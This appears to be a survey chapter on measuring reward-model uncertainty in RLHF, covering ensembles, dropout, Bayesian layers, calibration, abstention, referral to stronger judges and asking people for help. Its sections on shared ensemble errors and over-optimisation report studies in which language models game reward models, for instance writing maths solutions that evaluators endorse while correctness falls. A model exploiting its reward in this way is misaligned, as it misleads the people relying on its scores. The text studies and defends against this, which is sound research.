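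RLHF also depends on how far apart the scores are. *ResponseRank* proposes measuring how closely the predicted gaps between options correlate with the true gaps, regardless of which option is ahead. Developers can calculate this exactly only where they know the true values, as in a simulation.

No benchmark score seems to predict the results of RLHF well. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 sampling. However, when they used 17 reward models for RLHF, all but the weakest of those that shared the language model's starting model and were trained on similar prompts produced about equally good results, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest scorers helped little because they came from a different starting model. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models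 for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse RLHF results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the high scorer itself.

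## Measuring how uncertain a score is

A test on held-out options shows a model's average accuracy but not which scores are reliable. Several methods therefore estimate a margin of error for each score.

### Missing data and divided judges

Suppose a reward model gives two replies the same score, so it predicts that half of all judges will prefer each one. The estimated gap is zero whether 1,000 judges compared the replies and split 500 to 500, or only two did and disagreed. With 1,000 judges, a standard approximation puts the true gap within 0.12 points of zero, which means that between 47 and 53 per cent of judges prefer the first reply. With two judges, it puts the gap within 2.8 points of zero, which means that the share is between 6 and 94 per cent.

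Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, and more feedback reduces it. Disagreement among judges, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, remains no matter how many judges there are. A gap near zero between two replies' scores may mean that data is missing, that judges disagree, or that everyone finds the replies equally good. A Gaussian process predicts such a gap when both replies are far from the data, because both scores return to the default.

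A reward model can also give a large score gap to a pair of responses that people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. The judges disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other, mostly because of differences in taste or ambiguous requests. A reward model trained on the combined ratings gave an average gap of 1.57 points when the judges agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. It therefore scored many divisive pairs almost as decisively as clear ones. A model that predicts a range of scores for each response identified divisive pairs better, but that range reflects how much opinions vary, not a lack of data.

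### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same feedback, usually from different random starting weights. With K members, the score of an option is their mean and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

The next table shows five models that add up the values of facts and words. All five fit replies A, B and C exactly. Each also has a weight for running a command, which training leaves at its random starting value.

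| Value of a fact | Value of 100 words | C | Padded reply | Long reply | C plus a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.3 |
| **Standard deviation** | | **0** | **0.95** | **0** | **0.35** |

The five models give different scores to the padded reply, whose score the feedback did not determine, but they all give the long reply a 4. If value levels off beyond C, the long reply is worth only 2, and all five scores are two points too high. An ensemble can reveal weights that the feedback did not determine, but not an error that all its models share, such as the assumption that value rises in a straight line.

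The standard deviation for the reply that runs a command depends on how the developer set the models' starting weights. If the unused weight starts at zero in every model, they all score the reply 2 and the standard deviation is zero. If it starts at random values, the standard deviation is 0.35, but this only reflects how widely those values were scattered. Scattering them ten times as widely would give 3.5, with no change in what anyone knows about commands.

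The disagreement over the padded reply is also easily lost. A penalty on large weights pulls all five models towards 0.3 per fact and 0.1 per 100 words, so they all give the reply a score of 0.2. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, avoids this by penalising each model for moving away from its own random starting weights.

Ensemble members can also appear to disagree even when their preferences are identical. Only differences between scores matter, so one model can score every response ten points higher than another and still make the same predictions. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid this problem with a model that takes two responses together and directly estimates the difference between their scores. *RewardUQ* instead adds a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each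 training pair near zero.

### Dropout, Bayesian layers and distance

Training many large models takes a lot of compute. *Dropout* requires only one model, and randomly switches off some of the network's internal numbers each time the model scores a response. The developer scores the same response perhaps 20 times, then takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, as with an ensemble.

A *Bayesian linear layer* leaves the rest of the network fixed and treats only the weights in the final sum as uncertain. Its uncertainty about a response is

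$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

Here z is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists for the preferred and rejected responses in a comparison. H adds up how much the compared responses differed in each direction, where a direction is a particular mixture of attributes, such as more words with fewer facts. The constant λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, sets how much the model assumes about the weights before any feedback. Because the formula uses the inverse of H, the uncertainty is small in directions where the comparisons varied a lot and large where they hardly varied. (The full version of H gives more weight to comparisons whose outcome the model finds hard to predict. *RewardUQ* leaves this out to save computing time.)

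Suppose judges have made 100 comparisons of A with B or B with C, and λ is 1. Each comparison involves a difference of 3 facts and 100 words, or (3, 1), so H is 1,001 in that direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. Measured from A, z is (6, 2) for C and (0, 2) for the padded reply. C's z lies entirely in the direction the comparisons cover, so its uncertainty is 0.20. The padded reply's z lies mostly in the perpendicular direction, so its uncertainty is 1.90. With 10,000 comparisons, C's uncertainty falls to 0.02, but the padded reply's stays at 1.90.

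A Gaussian process instead becomes more uncertain the further an option is from the judged ones. The next table compares the four methods. The dropout method uses weights of 0.3 and 0.1, switches off each attribute 10 per cent of the time and scales up the rest. The last column uses the earlier Gaussian process, with κ at 0.1, and treats the scores of A, B and C as known. Each method has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

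| Reply | Ensemble | Dropout | Bayesian layer | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Padded reply | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.90 | 0.56 |
| Long reply | 0 | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| C plus a command | 0 or 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.31 |

The Gaussian process gives its highest uncertainty to the long reply, because it does not assume a straight line. Dropout also gives that reply a high uncertainty, but only because the reply's score is high. In this example, dropout's uncertainty depends on how much each attribute contributes to the score, not on how well the feedback covers that attribute, so it is close to zero for the padded reply. Dropout should be less crude in a real network, which spreads information over many overlapping numbers, than it is with two attributes. For the command, the Bayesian layer's uncertainty of about 1 comes almost entirely from the choice of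 λ, much as the ensemble's came from its starting weights.

In a reward model, both the Bayesian layer and the Gaussian process depend on the network's representation. If the network represents the reply that runs a command almost exactly as it represents C, neither method can detect that the reply is new. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). SNGP constrains the network so that inputs far from the training data stay far away in the representation, and uses an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. SNGP does not help when a response is worded much like a good one but has a very different value.

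### Calibration and the RewardUQ comparison

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated reward model gives the first response a 70 per cent chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, the first response should win in about 70 of them. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Suppose half the predictions are at 70 per cent and come true 60 per cent of the time, and the other half are at 90 per cent and come true 85 per cent of the time. The error is 0.075.

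*RewardUQ* compares four methods by both calibration and accuracy:

| Method | Models or passes | Retrains the language model? | Largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks on top of one language model | 20 | No | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters (small sets of added weights in all layers) | 8 | Only through the adapters | 4 billion |
| Dropout in an implicit reward model | 20 | Yes | 4 billion |
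| Bayesian linear layer | 1 | No | 32 billion |

The training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. Some of the starting models were general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were versions with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. All the tests used RewardBench.

The main measure gives each response a range equal to its score plus or minus a multiple of the score's uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses do not overlap. A method does well if it is often confident when right and rarely confident when wrong, after adjusting for overall accuracy.

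The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the smallest training set. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. With a general model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the representation. This suggests that uncertainty estimates, like scores, depend heavily on how well the representation separates good responses from bad ones. The 26 million earlier comparisons may also have made RewardBench more familiar to the tuned models.

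Improvements on the main measure got smaller as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The share of pairs on which a model was confidently right rose with size, and the share on which it was confidently wrong fell, but more slowly. Small models were also slightly overconfident in their more decisive predictions, though most of their predictions were close to 50 per cent. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 for all the methods.

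The ranking of methods depends partly on how wide their ranges are set. *RewardUQ* multiplies the uncertainty by 2 for the small-network ensemble and for dropout, but by 0.5 for the Bayesian layer, and a narrower range makes more predictions count as confident. Low calibration error, like high overall accuracy, can also hide failures on a rare kind of option.

By design, *RewardUQ* does not cover what happens when a developer trains a language model on the scores. This training changes which responses the reward model scores, so an uncertainty estimate that works on RewardBench may fail on the new responses.

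### Errors that all members share

In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to choose which responses people should judge next, and found no significant improvement over choosing at random. On artificial data, where they knew how noisy the judgements were, disagreement was only weakly correlated with the model's actual errors. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

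Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then trained five reward models from each language model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

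Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in later training. In the comparison using the largest reward models, each method chose the best of 64 summaries written by a language model. The chosen summaries beat those of the original model 90 per cent of the time with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3 per cent with the second and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model.

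All members of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the feedback were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. This happens with the long reply in the five-model example.

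A simple formula shows why disagreement can be a poor guide to error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all J models share and an independent part e of its own. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(e)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. The shared part drops out of the disagreement entirely. Take five models whose shared error has a variance of 1 and whose separate errors each have a variance of 0.25. Their disagreement is 0.2, and the variance of the mean's error is 1.05. Five other models with no shared error and separate errors of variance 1 disagree four times as much, at 0.8, but the variance of their mean's error is only 0.2.

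No calculation on the scores alone can separate shared error from true quality. If every model overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and the models shared no error. A developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another model, and their analysis shows that mistakes by that model look like errors shared by the panel.

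Training against such a panel can reproduce its shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's average score is biased, adding members leads to a language model that is optimal for the biased score. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to write mathematical solutions that most of the evaluating models endorsed. The combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

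The members of a more varied ensemble should share fewer errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared answers from five language models made by different developers. Among the 5 per cent of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the correct ones did. The study did not test reward scores, but the same reasoning applies to the reward models that favoured "Love" or "Freedom". An ensemble built entirely on Gemma would probably agree on "Love", and adding members built on Llama would show that the feedback had not settled the question.

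### Does uncertainty rise on unfamiliar responses?

Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an SNGP model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 comparisons. Its uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on comparisons like those it was trained on, even for pairs with similar predicted score gaps. Within each benchmark, the model was also less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty.

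The model was right on 79.3 per cent of held-out pairs of the kind it was trained on, 87.3 per cent of pairs in RewardBench and 68.0 per cent in RM-Bench. It was more accurate on RewardBench than on the held-out pairs, even though it was also more uncertain there. Accuracy was probably higher because benchmark designers choose pairs with a clear answer, while ordinary preference data include many pairs on which judges differ. Higher epistemic uncertainty can therefore correctly indicate unfamiliar material without implying lower accuracy.

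Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity more directly. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical responses, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual. After training the network only on answers to school mathematics problems, they used it to pick the most familiar of 512 answers to each new problem. On school mathematics, the chosen answer was correct 80.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for the answer the reward model scored highest. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 22.1 and 1.7 per cent. The signal evidently picks out many answers the reward model overrates, even on unfamiliar tasks. But like the distance penalty in RLHF, it measures how unusual an answer is rather than how good it is.

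In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), training language models more conservatively moved their responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the ensemble's disagreement rose at every step. *Pessimism's Paradox* suggests that the low variety of the responses has something to do with this. Distance from the centre is also a crude measure of coverage. B is the average of the three judged replies, and when length is measured in hundreds of words, the padded reply is exactly as far from B as A and C are. But the five models in the ensemble agree on A and C and disagree on the padded reply, because it differs from B in a direction the comparisons never covered.

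## Whether to abstain, ask or act cautiously

When a system's score for an option is uncertain, the system can act on the score anyway, pick a safer option, ask for help, or abstain, which means leaving the decision to someone or something else. The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, not only on how uncertain the score is.

### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose that acting on a prediction gains 1 point if the prediction is right and loses k points if it is wrong, while abstaining costs c points, for example in delay. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. That is at least as good as −c if

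$$p \ge \frac{k - c}{1 + k}$$

Suppose a correct action gains 1 point, a wrong action loses k = 9 points and abstaining loses c = 0.5 points. The system should then act only if it is at least 85 per cent likely to be right. If delay did more harm and abstaining lost 5 points, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

This rule requires the true probability p, but the system has only its own estimate. If it estimates 0.95 and that is correct, acting is worth 0.5 points. If predictions at that level are correct only 60 per cent of the time on novel options, acting on one is worth −3.0 points, compared with −0.5 for abstaining.

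A check of average accuracy can miss this. If a fifth of the cases given a probability of 0.95 are novel, 88 per cent of the predictions come true overall. That is above the threshold, so a developer relying on the average will let the system act every time. Abstaining on the novel fifth would save 2.5 points per case.

### Five responses to an uncertain score

| Response | What the system does | What it needs |
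|---|---|---|
| Refuse to score | Rejects any option whose uncertainty is above a limit | An acceptable default, and an uncertainty estimate that is high for the options it gets wrong |
| Subtract a penalty | Ranks options by score minus a multiple of the uncertainty | The same kind of estimate, and a sensible size for the penalty |
| Plan for the worst plausible reward | Ranks options by the lowest score that any plausible reward function gives them | A set of functions that includes one close to the truth, and a reference option |
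| Use a stronger judge | Sends uncertain cases to a slower, more accurate model | A judge that is better on those particular cases |
| Ask a person | Waits for advice or hands over control | Someone who is available in time and can judge the option |

*RewardUQ* notes that most studies of abstaining, asking or acting cautiously have tried only one way of estimating uncertainty, so a poor result may be due to that estimate.

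The five models that all fit replies A, B and C show what penalties and worst-case scoring can achieve. The penalty is half the variance of the five scores.

| Reply | Average score | Average minus penalty | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Padded reply | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.4 |
| Long reply | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| C plus a command | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.5 |

Both methods put the reply that runs a command below C, but only because the models happened to start with different weights on commands. Neither method affects the long reply, because all five models give it similar scores. The Gaussian process gave it a score of 1.16 and an uncertainty of 0.99. Subtracting the uncertainty from the score leaves 0.17, so the system would almost certainly reject the reply. That would be a mistake if readers do value 14 facts at 4 points.

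### Terrain the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case planning to a simulated robot. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and writes a reward function that works well on a map with only dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross a map where 5 per cent of the squares are lava. If it follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

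Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour on the map the designer had in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

Here w is the list of true weights on the terrains, φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain on the routes that the written reward produces on the original map, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The original map has no lava, so the entry for lava in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava drops out. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and a heavy penalty remains as plausible as none. The weight on commands that training never changes is undetermined in the same way, but here the robot represents the gap as uncertainty. It draws a sample of plausible weights,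 scores each square by the lowest value that any of them gives it, and goes around the lava.

The method worked reliably when the robot could read the type of terrain directly. It also worked when the robot had only 50 sensor readings per square and the designer had fitted a reward to those readings. The method did much worse when the robot first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot sometimes labelled lava as a target. Uncertainty about the reward helps little if the description of an option leaves out what is new about it.

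Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix. If C's score is set to zero in each of the five models, the version of C that runs a command scores 0.3, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2 or 0.3, so its worst case is −0.5 and C wins. If the version with the command is set to zero instead, C scores −0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 or −0.3, so its worst case is −0.3 and the command wins. The winner changes even though the feedback is the same, because comparisons do not determine where zero is. A variance penalty has the same flaw. Both methods favour the reference option because its score has no uncertainty, so the designer has to choose a reference that is known to be acceptable. For the robot, one candidate was staying where it was, but its average behaviour on the original map worked best.

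### Penalties against over-optimisation

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to language models. They repeated the 2022 over-optimisation experiments using ensembles of five small reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They compared the ensemble's average score, its average minus a variance penalty, and its lowest score.

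With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, neither of the cautious scores led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. All three did better than a typical single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a weak penalty on distance from the starting model. The penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong to prevent over-optimisation, and at that strength it considerably lowered the quality of the responses.

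Using the lowest score in an ensemble prevents a response from being overrated as long as at least one member does not overrate it. In this study, the members shared a pretrained model and the same feedback, and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They could therefore make the same errors, as ensemble members did in a later study by Eisenstein and colleagues.

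Yu and colleagues instead penalise a response for being unfamiliar. They choose the response with the highest value of

$$r(x, y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y) \rVert^2$$

where T is the reward model's internal representation of the response, P is the small network's prediction of it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 512 candidate answers to school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 71.5 per cent for the score alone to 81.1. The reward model had peaked at 79.3 per cent with fewer candidates, so the penalty did more than undo the damage from searching too hard.

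On less familiar problems, using the reward model's score made results worse. Subtracting the penalty from the score gave 11.0 per cent on the varied reasoning tasks, half the figure for ignoring the score and picking the most familiar answer. On harder mathematics, subtracting the penalty gave 10.1 per cent and picking the most familiar answer gave 11.9 per cent. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting unusual formats. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer ignored the required layout. An unusual layout is a useful warning in school mathematics but would be a poor reason to reject an original essay.

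Best-of-n sampling also always returns an answer. Even the best method was right on only 22.1 per cent of the varied tasks. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a mistake lost 9 and abstaining scored 0, its answers would average −6.8 points, and the system would do far better to give none. A system that ranks candidates cautiously still needs a threshold below which it returns nothing.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

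A language model that reasons before giving a verdict is slower than a reward model but often more accurate. Xu and colleagues' SNGP reward model showed higher uncertainty on unfamiliar benchmarks, and they used that uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses to send to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For comparison, they also sent it the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Percentage of pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
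|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| About 43 per cent of pairs referred, at random | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| The same number referred, by uncertainty | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on every pair | 92.3 | 88.1 |

Referring the uncertain pairs to the judge achieved 86 per cent of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69 per cent on RM-Bench. This took about half as long as referring every pair. It took somewhat longer than referring random pairs (609 seconds compared with 541 on RewardBench) because the judge spent more time on the uncertain ones.

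Referral helped most in subjects where the judge was much more accurate than the reward model. On RM-Bench, it raised accuracy in mathematics from 59.5 to 83.5 per cent. In safety, where the judge alone scored 92.0 per cent, accuracy rose only from 91.2 to 92.7. The reward model and the judge can also complement each other. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, each was right about 96 per cent of the time, and together they reached 98.3 per cent.

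Xu and colleagues refer a pair of replies to a stronger judge only when the uncertainty is epistemic. If people are evenly divided about the two replies, there is no winner for the judge to find, and it may declare a tie.

The system was also used to train a language model, with 18 per cent of the comparisons referred. With uncertainty-based referral, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, was 29.8 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent without referral and 28.5 per cent with random referral. These differences are small, and on another benchmark one of the random runs did as well as the best uncertainty-based run.

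### Error rates and coverage

Research on when language models should decline to answer usually reports both coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Each is misleading alone. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of them right, while another answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The second might also be right 99 per cent of the time if it answered only the 5 per cent it was surest about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

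At a coverage of c (no longer the cost of abstaining), they split the risk into

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1 - c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

where r₀ is the original error rate, G_ans is the net number of errors corrected per answer given, and G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. It has 16 errors left among 70 answers, a risk of 23 per cent. If training also corrects seven of those errors, the risk falls to 13 per cent, although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

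This distinction affects how to interpret results from *abstention training*, which rewards a model for declining questions it would get wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared one leading method with an untrained model plus a separate confidence estimate. Of the answers each model withheld, 84.29 per cent were originally wrong for the trained model and 84.64 per cent for the untrained one. The trained model had lower risk because its answers were better. The researchers also trained models for accuracy alone, then added a confidence threshold. At the same coverage, these models' average risk was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than that of models given three kinds of abstention training.

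For preference learning, this suggests improving the score while keeping the rule for abstaining separate. The developer can then raise the threshold for risky actions without retraining. However, training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so Zhang and colleagues had to refit the separate estimate afterwards.

### Guarantees and why novelty breaks them

A developer can also choose the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. In the method of Dong and Shinnou (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, the developer sets aside some cases with known answers, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold, they count the n answers the system would give and the errors among them, then add a margin for chance. One version of the upper limit on the true risk is

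$$\frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

where γ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With 50 errors in 1,000 answers and γ = 0.05, the limit is 8.9 per cent. A developer who tries 20 thresholds has to divide γ by 20, which raises it to 10.5 per cent. The method picks the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the limit below the target. If none does, it reports that the target is unattainable.

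The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. New options break this assumption by definition. If none of the 1,000 calibration answers ran a command, their error rate can't show how often answers that run commands are wrong. The system may still accept an answer that runs a command, because its uncertainty can be low when the text looks familiar.

Even a modest change of source can cause problems. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether another model's answers to trivia questions were correct. They scored each decision so that answering has a positive expected score only if the probability that the answer is right exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is the earlier example with k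 = 9 on a different scale.

Compared with using the answering model's own calibrated confidence, the predictor raised coverage on new trivia questions from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent over two thresholds and cut the risk from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. The same predictor, unchanged, was less reliable on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. At the 0.85 threshold, where no more than 15 per cent of answers should be wrong, its risk was 33.8 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent on the trivia questions, and always abstaining would have scored better. Grading errors explained some of the excess, as a partial human review found correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. After those corrections, the average score on NQ-Open was close to zero, so answering was still no better than abstaining.

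The predictor still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79 per cent of the time on NQ-Open, compared with 85 per cent on trivia. Fresh calibration cases could therefore correct its overconfidence on NQ-Open, but they would not help with a reply whose danger the uncertainty estimate misses. Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot repair errors in how a system ranks its cases. Rescaling the probabilities would not move harmful commands out of the most trusted replies.

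### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Asking has an advantage over refusing because the answer also helps with later cases. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies what asking can guarantee when some mistakes are permanent. It starts with an agent facing two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, and trying one may permanently settle the outcome, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

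One approach gives the agent a mentor who shows, on request, what they would do in the current situation. The agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks in unfamiliar ones. The method assumes that a lesson learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably the more the situations differ. Under this assumption, the agent's average reward provably approaches the mentor's over time, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

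"Long enough" can be very long. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed average shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about four million times as many with ten. Real systems may do better than this worst-case limit, but the agent also needs a distance measure that classes a reply containing a command as unfamiliar.

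*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) suggests that agents can learn to ask better questions. It describes agents that write database queries or software and can ask for clarification. Rewarding them for well-aimed questions on 120 tasks improved both their questions and their success on other tasks. Training on database tasks also improved their questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This transfer is encouraging, but recognizing an ambiguous request is different from recognizing an option whose value nobody has judged.

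Other projects deal with changes in the situation itself. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which an agent must decide when to hand control to an expert in a changed environment, without having worked with the expert in training. In an example from *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), an agent looking for a stuffed toy kept searching the same room until a trained helper model called for two interventions. The helper learned from recorded situations, and a main concern was how well it would handle unrecorded ones.

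### Whether the answers are worth having

Suppose the system loses half a point for asking a person, and then follows the advice. With k = 9, asking for advice that is right with probability h is worth h − 9(1 − h) − 0.5. If h is 0.99, asking is worth 0.4, so the system should act alone only if it is at least 94 per cent sure. If h is below 0.9, asking is worse than abstaining.

People may well fall below that level on options they have never tried, as the Danish drivers in Jensen and colleagues' study did when they misjudged electric cars before using one. A developer can improve the advice by asking about consequences, such as which files a command would delete, or by letting people try the option where mistakes do little harm. A stronger language model has the same problem, because its judgment of an unfamiliar option is also an extrapolation.

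Questions also take up reviewers' attention. If a service writes 10,000 replies a day and refers 1 per cent of them for a three-minute review, the reviews take five hours a day. Reviewers who rush or tire may drop below the 90 per cent at which their advice is worth having. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, note that frequent or badly timed requests add to an operator's workload, while late ones can lead to irreversible failures. They train a robot on records of when past interventions helped, so that it asks mainly when help is likely to be useful. In a situation unlike any in the records, the robot has to extrapolate to estimate whether help would be useful.

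### When to avoid the unknown and when to try it

Caution can block improvements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. Sometimes trying the new option is better. Suppose a new kind of reply has a 30 per cent chance of being good and would be useful 1,000 times, gaining 1 point each time, while a bad reply loses 9 points. The threshold of 85 per cent rules it out. But if the developer can see the result of the first attempt and stop if it is bad, trying it gains an average of 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 9, or about 294 points. This reasoning applies only when the harm is visible and repairable, so it doesn't cover a command that wipes a disk.

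There may also be no safe default. A driverless car cannot abstain at 100 kilometres an hour, and stopping in a fast lane may be worse than an uncertain manoeuvre. If a planner declines to forecast passenger numbers for a new railway, the government will still decide whether to build it. A wide range of forecasts and a design that leaves room for a larger car park are more useful. In such cases, c in the formula rises towards k and the threshold falls towards zero, so the system should take the best action available.

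Abstention therefore helps most when a mistake does much more harm than a delay, someone can take over in time, and the uncertainty estimate is high for the options that would go wrong. For running commands, only the first two conditions hold reliably. A safer approach there is a fixed rule to ask before taking any kind of action that no judge has evaluated, whatever its score. Someone must first list the kinds of action, but the rule does not rely on a reward model to detect new ones.

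The developer can relax the rule as evidence accumulates. With k = 9 and c = 0.5, the system may act alone if its error rate is below 15 per cent. If people review 19 proposed commands and find no mistakes, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below that limit, provided later commands are of the same kind. If a bad command would lose 999 points instead of 9, the error rate has to be below 0.15 per cent, and the developer needs about 2,000 commands without a mistake to be equally confident.
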